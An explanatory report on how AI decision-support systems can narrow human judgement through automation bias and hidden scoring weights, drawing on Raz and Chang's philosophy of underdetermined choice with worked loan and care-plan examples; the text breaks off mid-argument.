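# AI decision support: how recommendations can narrow human judgement, and how to keep the human an effective decision-maker

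## What decision-support systems do and how they can narrow a choice

A decision-support system is software that informs, ranks, shortlists or recommends options while a person makes the final choice. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, dates the first ones to the 1960s. Machine learning, more computing power and very large datasets have since brought them into courts, welfare offices, police forces and armies. Hospitals use them to read scans, and banks use them to score borrowers. A person still signs the decision in all these places, but how much of the deciding that person does can vary. The software can improve a human choice, but it can also narrow it, meaning that it reduces the options, reasons or evidence the person actually weighs.

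People have good reason to want decision support. They judge similar cases differently, run short of time, make mistakes and let prejudice affect their judgement, and Kozlovski lists these weaknesses among the arguments for such systems. Experiments show that people do better with AI help than alone, though working alone is a modest standard for comparison. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI help outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor with 1,955 measured effects, puts the gain at 0.53 standard deviations.

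Engineers often place both decision-support systems and systems that leave people no final choice on a ten-level scale of automation from Parasuraman and colleagues, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces. At level one the computer gives no help. At level two it offers every alternative, at level three it narrows them to a few, at level four it suggests one, and at level five it carries out that suggestion if the human approves. Towards the top of the scale it acts first and informs the person afterwards, or informs nobody. The aviation-safety site SKYbrary puts decision-support tools for air traffic controllers at levels two to five.

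The scale shows who formally makes the final decision, but that may differ from who makes it in practice. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA amounted to a fully automated decision, although a bank employee formally granted or refused each loan. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data-protection authority CNIL, explains that the employees systematically relied on the score and never contested it, so the court did not count their intervention as meaningful. By this reasoning, the way people use a decision-support system can turn it into one that makes decisions, even if the software stays the same.

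### From a description to a single recommendation

The simplest decision-support systems only describe a case by pointing out some of its features, as a heatmap laid over a mammogram does. Even a description can steer the user's judgement. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report an experiment in which 92 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions and aids such as heatmaps. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI suggestion was right and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists studied the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

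A prediction adds a claim about what will happen. COMPAS, a tool used in the United States justice system, turns answers about a defendant's criminal history, behaviour and personal circumstances into scores for the risk of reoffending, and judges often use the scores to decide whether to release defendants before trial. A score is not an instruction, but it is hard to dispute because, as Barot points out, someone who wants to propose a different number would usually have to redo the inference that produced it.

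A ranking puts cases or options in order. The Dutch authorities used a system to detect fraudulent child benefit claims. Scoring claims for risk also orders them, and an office that cannot investigate every claim will start with those that have the highest scores.

With a shortlist, the person sees only a few candidates. Romeo and Conti review a study in which 30 physicians read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) without help, with one automated diagnosis, or with several to choose from.

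A recommendation marks one option as the one to choose. In one study, psychiatrists chose antidepressants for fictitious patients. For some patients, they also saw a machine-learning system's choice with a short justification. According to Barot, the psychiatrists did about equally well with and without the recommendations, and worse than the system alone in both cases. When the system's choice differed from an expert panel's, psychiatrists who saw it did worse than colleagues who had no recommendation.

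Shortlists get less attention than single recommendations but are probably common in at least some fields. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) examined 36 systems in which people and software explore data together, and 20 of them offered the user a few options instead of the full range.

### Four routes, one loan officer

A loan officer at a small bank might have three applications and money for only one. A bakery wants a second oven, a garage wants to move to larger premises, and a nursery in its first year wants to hire staff. Without software, she would read all three files, call the owners, and perhaps offer one of them half the sum. Software can narrow this choice in four ways.

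A system may hide some options from the person deciding. Suppose it filters out any business younger than two years before the list reaches her. She compares the bakery and the garage conscientiously but never learns about the nursery. If the screen has only one button for approval and one for refusal, she can't choose the half-sized loan either. Studying the visible files more carefully won't make either option available. Leaving options out can help, as the title of *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports. But whoever sets the filter has made part of the decision, and the choice of an option set (the options the system lets a person see or choose from) needs its own justification.

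A system may also mark one option, making the others less prominent. Suppose someone deciding which business to back sees three files on the screen, with the bakery at the top under a green label. If she clicks through to the garage's file, she does so to check whether anything in it beats the bakery, which is a different question from the one she would have asked if the files were unlabelled. The label does most harm when the choice is underdetermined, meaning that the reasons neither favour one business over the other nor make them equally good. It then presents one defensible answer as the best answer.

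She may also demand less evidence. She normally wants two years of accounts and a conversation with a supplier before she says yes, but when she sees a score of 91 beside the bakery's name, she stops at the summary page. She still has all the options and is willing to disagree, but she never collects the facts that would have made her disagree. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) cites experimental work that treats such acceptance as a calculation, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of accepting the recommendation. If that is right, people will check a better system less. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a consistent finding from a study of recruiters, in which those with the higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than those given an AI that the researchers had deliberately made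 imperfect. Less checking does not always lead to worse decisions, though. In another hiring experiment, which Romeo and Conti review, a dashboard that combined everything into one matching score reduced checking but did not measurably lower the quality of the decisions.

Finally, going against the system may be too burdensome. The officer has read everything and prefers the garage, but to choose it she must write a justification and find a manager to countersign. She will also be blamed if the garage defaults, whereas the software would be blamed for a default by the bakery. Barot describes how people have a reason to accept an algorithm's advice when their organisation holds the algorithm responsible, because departing from that advice looks burdensome to them. This deviation cost (the effort, blame or liability she expects) rules out the garage without changing her judgement of the two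 businesses.

All four versions can leave the same line in the bank's records, "recommendation accepted, bakery funded." An auditor who reads only that line can't tell which version happened, and they need very different remedies. For example, training the officer to be more sceptical won't help if she never saw the nursery, and restoring the nursery to the list won't address the countersignature.

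### Automation bias and related concepts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output with less checking than the case calls for. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a well-known demonstration from aviation. Pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots with the automated checklist did so, even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of those with a traditional checklist.

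Researchers call acting on a wrong output an error of commission, and failing to act because no alert came an error of omission. The loan officer makes the first error if she follows a recommendation to fund the bakery despite missed payments in its accounts, and the second if she lets an odd invoice pass because the software raised no fraud warning. Jovchevski and colleagues also separate weak automation bias, in which she never opens the accounts, from strong automation bias, in which she sees the missed payments and follows the recommendation anyway. They regard the weak form as close to negligence and the strong form as deference to a machine. Both forms require that she had access to contrary evidence. If her employer gives her a workload that makes checking impossible, they would not call the result automation bias, and it seems fair to hold the employer responsible instead.

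The review by Romeo and Conti covers 35 peer-reviewed experimental studies from January 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven were in healthcare, and the rest were in fields such as finance, public administration, hiring and defence. The studies usually measured how often people agreed with wrong advice. Two of the medical studies, the one on electrocardiograms and one in which 27 radiologists scored mammograms with AI suggestions, give an idea of the size of the effect.

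| Readers | Accuracy without wrong advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms: highly experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Electrocardiograms: cardiology fellows | 84.9% | 41.7% |
| Electrocardiograms: other physicians | 86.4% | 27.4% |

These drops are very large, and experience reduces but does not prevent them. However, they cover only cases in which the advice was wrong, and experiments include many such cases. In the electrocardiogram study, half of the single automated diagnoses were incorrect. A system in daily use should err far less often. But earlier work that Romeo and Conti cite suggests that people trust a more accurate system more and check it less, so they may be more likely to miss its rare errors.

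Romeo and Conti's review doesn't show how common automation bias is in ordinary work. They included only English-language journal studies of automation bias or over-reliance, and they acknowledge that their search terms missed relevant papers. Three of the 35 studies also found no automation bias. In one, participants making decisions about teachers' contracts followed the algorithm selectively. They counted a low score more heavily against a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than against a Dutch teacher with a similar score. The other two studies, of police officers and mental-health practitioners, also point to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes.

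Romeo and Conti answer that confirmation bias cannot explain an experiment in which radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI but still relied on it. That reply is weaker than it looks, because Barot notes that doctors in the same experiment tended to follow advice whether it was labelled as coming from a human or a machine. She suggests they may simply have seen the advice before forming an opinion. This is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees influences their later judgements. It requires no special faith in computers, so the green label would influence the loan officer even if she thought the software was mediocre.

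Over-reliance means following the system's advice when it is wrong, for whatever reason, and under-reliance means rejecting its advice when it is right. In forecasting experiments that Barot describes, people who had seen an algorithm err turned to human forecasts, even when the humans' error rate was up to twice as high. A loan officer makes the same mistake by rejecting the system's recommendation to lend to a sound bakery because a business it recommended last month went bankrupt. If a bank reduces over-reliance by making its staff suspicious of all the system's advice, under-reliance will increase.

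Complementarity means that a person and a system together do better than either does alone. This is much harder than beating the unaided person, and on average the combinations tested in experiments don't achieve it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human and the AI alone, and *AutoAnalysis* now puts the shortfall at 0.35, over 171 measured effects. The results vary a lot. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the combinations in the 2024 data gained 0.46 where the human was the better of the two and lost 0.54 where the AI was. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell which advice to reject.

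Double counting may be part of the problem. If the officer and the software have read the same accounts, its score adds little to what she already knows, yet she may treat it as an independent second opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who neglect this overlap. In its model, when the overlap is high, it is never best for the person to decide with the machine's help; it is best for either the person or the machine to decide alone.

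People may also be able to learn more than the experiments show. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures and found that most neglected design features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. Studies that gave such feedback showed somewhat better joint results, but this finding is tentative because few experiments have varied feedback directly. Full feedback is hard to provide in lending, because the officer will wait a few years to find out whether the bakery repaid its loan and will never find out whether the garage would have repaid one.

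## Finding out whether the reasons settle the choice

Researchers can measure over-reliance on wrong advice only where they know the right answer. They know which mammograms came from women with cancer, so they can count how often a radiologist accepted the software's mistakes. But suppose the loan officer has complete accounts for the bakery and the garage, and both are equally likely to repay. The bakery would create more jobs, and the garage is the only repair shop for miles. She can't say that either loan is better. She may have overlooked something, or there may be no best loan, and nobody can judge her decision or the software's recommendation without knowing which is true.

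The usual starting point is the comparative view of rational choice, on which a person should choose the option that all the relevant reasons together best support. In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2012) defends a careful version she calls comparativism, on which how the options compare determines which choice is justified. If the bakery is the better loan, the officer should fund it. If the two are equally good, she may pick either. If they cannot be compared, no choice between them is justified.

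The officer needn't go through the comparison in her head, as long as her choice agrees with how the options actually compare. The reasons also needn't add up like weights. For example, a rule against considering an applicant's religion removes that fact from the comparison altogether, however strongly someone feels about it.

It does require her to say in what respect she is comparing. Kozlovski points out that "sushi is better than pizza" is shorthand for "better in some respect", such as taste. Likewise, the bakery may be the better loan for jobs but the worse one for local services. If the bank has never decided what its small-business lending is for, that may be why she finds the choice difficult, and a manager could remove the difficulty by stating the purpose in one sentence.

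### Law or the clarinet

The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz thought that even a complete brief would often not settle the choice. His best-known case is a person who must commit irrevocably to a career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Even if neither career is better, Raz thinks nobody could seriously suggest that the two have exactly the same value. The reasons make both careers eligible, meaning that it would be reasonable to choose or reject either one, but they don't determine which to choose.

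Raz didn't regard such cases as rare. *Beyond Rationalism* (Bridges, 2023) quotes him as holding that "in normal circumstances" a person finds several options with none better supported than the rest. Raz called this the basic belief. *Charity or char*, a review of his work in Times Higher Education, gives the example of someone with a small pay rise who can give more to charity or hire a cleaner. The reasons for each are clear but so different that it seems impossible to rank them. *Incommensurability and agency* (Raz, 1999) concludes that reasons alone can't explain what people want.

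Chang reconstructs the argument for the claim as follows. People usually have several reasonable options. If one were best, it would be the only reasonable one, and exact ties are too rare to explain why there are usually several. So options that are neither better than one another nor equal must be reasonable to choose. The first step rests on everyday experience, which is decent evidence about desserts and holidays but weaker evidence about loans and surgery, where people may call several options reasonable only because they don't know enough to exclude any.

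Raz's use of the word "incommensurable" has caused some confusion. He applies it to law and the clarinet, but Chang and Kozlovski use it only for options without a common unit of measurement. In this report's terms, Raz's cases are underdetermined choices.

### What an underdetermined choice is not

Missing information is the easiest thing to mistake for reasons that don't settle a choice. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests asking whether the choice would still be difficult if the person knew all the relevant facts and everything about what matters. An investor torn between two shares would stop hesitating if she knew their future returns. Hospital staff sharing out scarce treatment in a pandemic could know every patient's prognosis and still not know whom to treat first. Nobody can answer Goodman's question in full, but the loan officer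 can answer part of it by trying to name a fact that would change her mind. If she can name one, such as the length of the garage's lease, she should find it out.

In an exact tie, by contrast, the options are equally good. A hungry donkey offered two identical bales of hay loses nothing by eating the one on the right. Philosophers call this picking rather than choosing, because the donkey has good reason to eat either bale but no reason to prefer one. Such ties are common only among nearly identical things.

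Incomparability is harder to establish. Chang calls two options comparable in some respect if a positive relation holds between them, meaning one that describes how they relate. "Better than" is positive, but "not better than" only rules out one relation, as "not red" only rules out one colour. "Neither better, nor worse, nor equal" combines three negatives, so it establishes incomparability only if there is no fourth way to compare things. Chang imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse" and therefore calls every tie incomparable. He has overlooked equality, and she thinks people who recognise only three relations may have overlooked something too.

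Finally, options may merely lack a common unit of measurement, which is very common and often harmless. Justice has no unit, yet an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair quotas. Similarly, an officer who can't express jobs and local services in the same unit may still be able to rank the two loans.

### The small-improvement argument

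Raz dismisses the idea that law and the clarinet are equally good without arguing against it. The small-improvement argument supplies what he leaves out. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, traces it to a 1974 paper by Ronald de Sousa, and notes that the statistician Leonard Savage had used a related test twenty years earlier to tell preference from indifference. Applied to Raz's example, with "better" meaning "better as a career for this person", it goes as follows:

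1. Law is neither better nor worse than the clarinet.
2. Law with a slightly shorter working week is better than law.
3. Law with a slightly shorter working week is still not better than the clarinet.
4. If law and the clarinet were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than the clarinet. By 2 and 3, that is false, so they are not equally good.
5. Law is therefore not better than the clarinet, not worse, and not equally good.

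The fourth step is easiest to see with weights. If two bags of flour weigh the same, adding a spoonful to either will tip the scale. If it doesn't, either the bags didn't weigh the same or the scale is too coarse to register a spoonful.

The first worry is that the person's judgement may be too coarse to notice that the shorter week makes law the better career. Chang's remedy is to make the improvement bigger, until it is clearly an improvement. It can't be too big, though, because law with a two-day week and a judge's salary would presumably be the better choice. The improvement has to be large enough to notice but too small to decide between the careers. Such an improvement often exists when the options differ greatly in kind, as these careers do.

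The second premise also requires the improvement to count in the respect under comparison. Adding a free holiday to the legal career may make the package more attractive without making law a better career, and the argument would then use "better" in two senses.

The argument depends mostly on its first and third premises. Chang cites empirical work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do make such judgements, but those judgements could be false. Someone who simply can't tell whether law is better hasn't shown that it isn't. Even if the premises are true, the argument only rules out the three usual relations and doesn't show what is true instead.

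### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that there is a true ranking of law and the clarinet, and the person doesn't know it. The strongest objection comes from cases in which nobody could know better than the person choosing. Chang's example is a patient who must accept either severe pain for a week or a moderate headache for a year. If only painfulness matters, the patient is the authority on it. She may judge that neither is less painful and that they aren't equally painful, and there is no hidden fact for her to discover. Chang adds that people don't need complete certainty to act. Someone on the way to work can be certain enough that he turned off the kitchen lights, though he would want to be much surer that he hadn't left a baby in the car. In the same way, a person can be certain enough that neither of two options is better.

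This shows at most that ignorance doesn't explain every case. In her 2012 paper, Chang grants that her grounds are not conclusive and that few important choices are matters of private authority. Real patients usually haven't felt either of the pains they must choose between. The loan officer has no special authority over the welfare of a baker's staff, so ignorance could still be the explanation in decisions like hers.

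Chang acknowledges in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that most philosophers who write on the subject prefer to explain hard cases as vagueness. On their view, "better career" is vague in the way "bald" is. Some men are clearly bald, others clearly aren't, and for a man with thinning hair there may be no fact about whether he is bald. Anyone who needs an answer can settle the question by arbitrarily making the word more precise. Whether law or the clarinet is the better career would be a borderline case of the same kind.

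Chang objects that an arbitrary ruling doesn't close the question in a hard case. If someone rules that law is the better career, we can still ask whether it is. She calls what is left over "resolutional remainder". A defender of vagueness can reply that rulings on baldness feel final only because so little depends on them. If the state paid a pension to bald men, the man with thinning hair would not accept an arbitrary ruling so calmly. Chang could answer that he would be disputing who deserves a pension, and that nobody would still wonder who is bald. The two sides disagree about what counts as settling a question, and more examples probably won't reconcile them.

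Raz's own explanation, as Kozlovski reports it, was incompleteness, meaning that the definition of a value may not fully fix how different criteria contribute to it. For example, the idea of a good career doesn't determine how much a steady income counts against a life of music, and no research would fill the gap. Chang's main objection is that this leaves the choice without a justification. She thinks Raz treats practical reason like the law. Brushing one's teeth is legal because no law forbids it, and the law doesn't need to cover toothbrushing because it falls outside the law's scope. But she argues that practical reason applies to every deliberate act, so a gap in it can't make an act permissible by default.

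Raz can fairly reply that the clarinettist's choice isn't justified by default, since she has excellent reasons to play the clarinet and no stronger reasons against it. His explanation of how she gets from two eligible careers to one is weaker. He suggests that people then do what they want, and adds that someone choosing between a banana and a pear who wants the banana would be irrational to take the pear. Chang asks what the wanting contributes, since Raz argued elsewhere that wants are not reasons. If the real reason is the creaminess of the banana, he had already counted it when he declared both fruits eligible.

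That leaves parity, which Chang (2002) argues for in *The possibility of parity*. Options on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Typically they differ in kind but are similar in overall value. Unlike equality, parity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Law can be on a par with the clarinet, and the clarinet with the improved version of law, even though the improved version is better than the original.

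Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, divides Chang's case into three steps. Chang argues that the usual relations don't hold between the options, that the options are comparable all the same, and that vagueness isn't responsible. The second step relies on what she calls the chaining argument. Mozart is clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, so the two are comparable. We can then imagine the sculptor improving a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no single small improvement in one respect can make a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

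The chaining argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". This is the most serious problem for parity, because without the chaining argument Chang has not shown that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable at all. Chang replies that comparability can be vague only if one of the relations that make it up is vague, but this doesn't rule out that one of them is. She also reports Andersson's objection that any difference can be broken into small ones, so her principle assumes what it is meant to prove. She answers that she claims the principle only for certain cases, such as this one, and invites readers to consider them. The argument for a fourth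 relation therefore depends on an intuition about selected examples.

### The coin-flip dispute

Only the ignorance explanation gives the loan officer a reason to keep looking for the better loan. The other three imply that she could finish her research and still have to choose, and their defenders disagree about how she may choose. Chang claims in *Human in the Loop!* that it is never intrinsically permissible to flip a coin between options on a par. "Intrinsically" means on the basis of how the options relate to each other, so the claim doesn't forbid flipping a coin to save time. Chang also allows a coin flip between two sealed boxes, between options that are truly incomparable, and when someone only needs to make a vague word more precise.

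When options are on a par, Chang wants the person to commit to one. The clarinettist puts her will behind some feature of the musical life, which gives her a new reason and makes the clarinet the option she has most reason to choose. Goodman contrasts these will-based reasons with the given reasons that were already there. An essay from the University of Oxford's ethics centre applies the idea to medicine, where staff and families may have to weigh relief of suffering against support for life. The essay argues that it makes sense for them to deliberate hard and decide actively even after the other reasons have run out, because doing so acknowledges the values at stake.

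Other philosophers see less need for this. James Griffin held that some options are only roughly equal. According to Chang's *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), he would treat them just like exactly equal options. It would then be fine to flip a coin. In the same paper, Chang says it is roughly right that a person may rationally choose either of two options on a par. Her later claim is consistent with that only if choosing an option differs in some important way from letting a coin select it.

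The difference is believable for a career, because someone who became a lawyer on a coin flip has missed a chance to decide what to care about. It is much less clear for the loan officer, who is choosing between two other people's applications. The baker might prefer a fair lottery to losing because the officer had committed herself to repair shops.

Chang's argument also risks circularity. In *Hard Choices*, she rejects indeterminacy as an explanation partly because it would always permit an arbitrary choice, and so couldn't account for what makes the choice hard. A philosopher who thinks hard choices are vague will accept the arbitrary choice. To persuade him, she needs an independent reason to think that choosing arbitrarily is wrong.

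Flipping a coin can do harm in a series of choices, though. Suppose someone flips between law with the shorter week and the clarinet, and gets the clarinet. Later she flips between the clarinet and law with the longer week, and gets law. She now has a worse version of a career she could have had at the start. With a fair coin, this will happen a quarter of the time. In 2005 Chang held that earlier choices constrain later ones, so someone who has chosen the clarinet over law with the shorter week may not then give it up for law with the longer week. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* she holds instead that hard cases rationally permit such losses, because people must be free to change direction, and she objects that treating hard cases as vague would forbid them. The two positions are difficult to reconcile. Anyone who repeatedly reviews the same patient's or borrower's options has good reason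 to follow the stricter one.

### A test with two care plans

Philosophers often illustrate the problem with an operation that prolongs life but leaves the patient in severe pain, set against a shorter life without pain. Suppose a care team has scored two plans for a seriously ill patient from 0 to 1 on each criterion. Plan A gets 0.9 for length of life and 0.4 for comfort. Plan B gets 0.5 and 0.8. If w is the weight on length and 1 − w the weight on comfort, the totals are:

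A = 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

B = 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.3w

A and B score equally when w is 0.5. B wins below that, and A wins above it. The team must now decide which weights are admissible, meaning that a reasonable person could defend them for this patient. If the admissible weights run from 0.55 to 0.7, A wins at all of them and the reasons settle the choice. If they run from 0.4 to 0.6, the range includes 0.5, so either option could win and the reasons don't settle the choice.

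The team can use the small-improvement argument to test whether A and B are simply tied. Better pain relief raises A's comfort score from 0.4 to 0.44, so A's total becomes 0.44 + 0.46w. The crossing point moves only to about 0.47, which is still inside the range.

| Plan | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.700 |
| A with better pain relief | 0.624 | 0.670 | 0.716 |
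| B | 0.680 | 0.650 | 0.620 |
| C | 0.480 | 0.475 | 0.470 |

B still wins at the low end of the range, so A and B were not tied. If 0.5 had been the only defensible weight, they would have tied at 0.65 and the pain relief would have settled the choice. For A to win across the whole range, the improvement would have to be much larger, raising the comfort score above about 0.53.

The check works in only one direction, because an improvement that decides the order doesn't prove that there was a tie before. If the lowest defensible weight had been 0.48, the original choice would still have been open, but the same pain relief would have settled it in A's favour.

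Plan C scores 0.45 for length and 0.5 for comfort. It is worse than B on both, so no weighting would rank it above B, and the team can drop it even though the choice between A and B is still open. The team should be strict about what counts as losing, however. Comfort covers pain, breathlessness and much else, so two plans might be on a par for comfort alone. In that case, a plan that is better for length and not worse for comfort isn't necessarily better overall. Brian Hedden makes the corresponding point about people. If we call an outcome better whenever it is better for someone and not worse for anyone else, and some outcomes are on a par, we can get a circle of outcomes in which each is better than the next.

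The same arithmetic helps to distinguish an open choice from missing information. Suppose the team thinks B's comfort score could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. The crossing point then lies between about 0.43 and 0.56. That is within the range of admissible weights, 0.4 to 0.6, so a more precise estimate wouldn't settle the order. If the score might be as low as 0.6, a better estimate would be worth getting, because A would win at every admissible weight if the score were 0.6.

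The weights mean nothing until the team has said what a full point on each criterion stands for. If the team rescored comfort so that B got 1.0 and A got 0.5, the crossing point would move to about 0.56, and the admissible range would have to move with it, though nothing about the patient would have changed. Adding the scores also assumes that extra months are worth the same however much pain the patient is in, which many patients would deny. The result also depends on who sets the limits of the range, since a team that wanted A could settle the choice by raising the lower limit to 0.51. The patient's own priorities may be a legitimate reason to narrow the range. If she says firmly that more time matters most to her, and the team can defend only weights near 0.7, A is the better plan for her.

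A philosopher who believes in vagueness could accept the method, since each weight looks like one way of making "better plan" precise. A defender of parity would resist it, partly because it needs numerical scores. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that if values commonly lack a shared unit, then cost-benefit analysis and health rationing by quality-adjusted life years (years of life, discounted for poor health) misrepresent the value of the options and are at best inaccurate.

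Another objection is to the model's structure. The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed representing an option's value by a range of numbers instead of a single number. In her 2005 reply, Chang proved that, on plausible assumptions, only one way of comparing such ranges allows parity. Under that rule, two options are on a par only when one range extends both higher and lower than the other. It follows that any three options on a par include two such that anything better than both is also better than the third.

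She thinks fruit juice is a counterexample. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par for taste. A mixture of apple and orange might be better than either without being better than pineapple, and the same could hold for each of the other pairs. No set of ranges can represent all three of these comparisons at once.

Her proof is about ranges of value, but the care-plan test has the same limitation. With two criteria, a plan wins throughout the range if it wins at both ends, so only its totals at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 matter. If three plans are all open against one another, any plan that beats the two outer ones at both ends must also beat the middle one. A third criterion, such as time spent at home, can remove the limitation because it creates more than two extreme weightings to check.

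Extra criteria don't answer Chang's deeper complaint, which is about the nature of the weights. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* she argues that it is a substantive question how to trade off the parts of a value such as justice, and that people who answer it differently hold rival conceptions of justice rather than just making one vague word precise in different ways. By the same reasoning, a doctor who puts the weight on length at 0.45 and a colleague who puts it at 0.55 disagree about what is good for the patient. If the hospital adopts 0.55 as policy, Plan A will have the higher total, but the two doctors will still disagree about which plan is better.

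## How a recommendation hides an open choice, and what to show instead

If a hospital sets its weight on length of life at 0.55, it has made part of every later decision in advance. A doctor who sees only that Plan A came first won't know this. The same problem can arise in any decision-support system that ranks options by a single score. When the choice is underdetermined, the order depends entirely on weights the user may never see.

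### How the weights disappear

Suppose the loan officer's bank buys software to rank her three applications. The software scores each business from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to repay, how many jobs the loan would create, and how much the loan would help local services. It then multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The supplier set the weights at 0.5 for repayment, 0.3 for jobs and 0.2 for local services. The last column of the table shows the totals if jobs and local services were weighted 0.25 each.

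| Business | Repayment | Jobs | Local services | Total, supplier's weights | Total, equal weights on jobs and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.700 |
| Garage | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| Nursery | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.670 | 0.675 |

Finally, the screen shows the highest total, "Bakery, 73", perhaps with the garage at 70 underneath, but it doesn't show the weights. The bakery and the garage are equally likely to repay, so their order depends only on the weights for jobs and local services. The bakery leads by 0.5 on jobs and trails by 0.6 on local services, so it wins only if jobs count more than 1.2 times as much as local services. The supplier's ratio is 1.5. Moving just 0.05 of weight from jobs to local services would reduce the ratio to 1 and put the garage first. It's quite possible that nobody at the bank has discussed which of these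 ratios to use.

Weights often come from engineering convenience. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) describes how a self-driving car picks its path by minimising a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use. Engineers set these weights by running test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear how much risk. Other systems learn their weights from data, so nobody chose them.

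Hiding the weights does little harm if the bakery would win at every ratio the bank could defend. But if some of those ratios would produce a different winner, the officer sees a three-point lead when the choice is actually open.

### The banana and the pear

Kozlovski argues that having the software explain its recommendation in the usual way won't help. He imagines a meal-planning system that recommends a banana for dessert instead of a pear, and gives the banana's creaminess as the reason. The user asks whether creaminess is better than the pear's sweetness, then whether soft fruits are better than crunchy ones, and the system answers no to both. When it says that there are also good reasons to choose the pear, but repeats that it chose the banana because it is creamy, the user replies, "I don't understand."

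The user is right to be puzzled, because creaminess is a good reason to eat a banana but sweetness is also a good reason to eat a pear. If a choice is justified by how the options compare, an explanation that mentions only one option can't justify it. The bank's software would have the same gap if it put "strong job creation" beside the bakery's name. That reason would be true, but if the garage had come first, "strong benefit to local services" would have been just as true.

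The explanation matters much more in Kozlovski's second case, where a system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, although the reasons don't settle the choice and it could reasonably have selected either. The doctor has to answer for the decision, so she needs to know why A was selected. If the system cites A's age, number of children or general health, she learns one thing in A's favour, but several other things still favour B. She couldn't use it to explain the decision to B's family.

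Naming a feature can still expose a bad reason. If the software listed a patient's ethnicity as a reason, the doctor would know to reject the recommendation, and Kozlovski accepts that such explanations may be enough to rule out clearly wrong reasons. But he notes that techniques for explaining opaque models can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the model computed.

A fuller explanation would list the reasons on both sides and the strength of each, as the philosopher Kevin Baum and colleagues have proposed. Kozlovski objects that a model may use thousands of variables that each contribute very little, so singling out a few would mislead. He also objects that any exact strengths given to the reasons may be made up. He imagines an officer deciding how to respond to soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. Someone could give every consideration a number and calculate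 the ideal punishment, but Kozlovski thinks doing so would be plainly absurd.

The second objection is a good argument against using exact weights, but not against displaying them. If the bank's software already uses a ratio of 1.5, hiding it doesn't make the ranking any less artificial. A useful explanation would give the ratio and the point at which the ranking reverses: "The bakery comes first because jobs count 1.5 times as much as local services. Below 1.2 times, the garage would come first." The officer can then see exactly what she would be disagreeing with, without the explanation implying that 1.5 is correct. A designer couldn't write anything so short for a model with thousands of variables, which is a reason to prefer simple scoring for choices like this one.

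Kozlovski also worries that a user who sees several reasonable options may be too confused to challenge the recommendation, and may gradually stop feeling that the decisions are hers. He reports no experiment on this, and a weak explanation could just as easily make people suspicious. But he may be right, because people who object to a recommendation usually look for a mistake in it. If the officer prefers the garage, she won't find a mistake in the recommendation of the bakery, which is also a reasonable choice. She may then conclude that she has no grounds to disagree, even though the garage is just as defensible.

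### Why an optimiser misses an open choice

A warning that the choice is open would help her, but something has to trigger it. Wang argues that current AI agents, meaning systems that make choices themselves, can't detect when a choice is underdetermined, because they choose by optimising and neither of the two standard ways to optimise for several objectives can identify such a choice. Wang calls the options in these cases "incommensurable", in Raz's sense of the word.

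A recommendation can hide an open choice by using a weighted sum, as the bank's table does. Each option gets a single total, so one option always comes out better than the other or exactly equal to it. A weighted sum cannot represent two options when neither is better and they are not equal.

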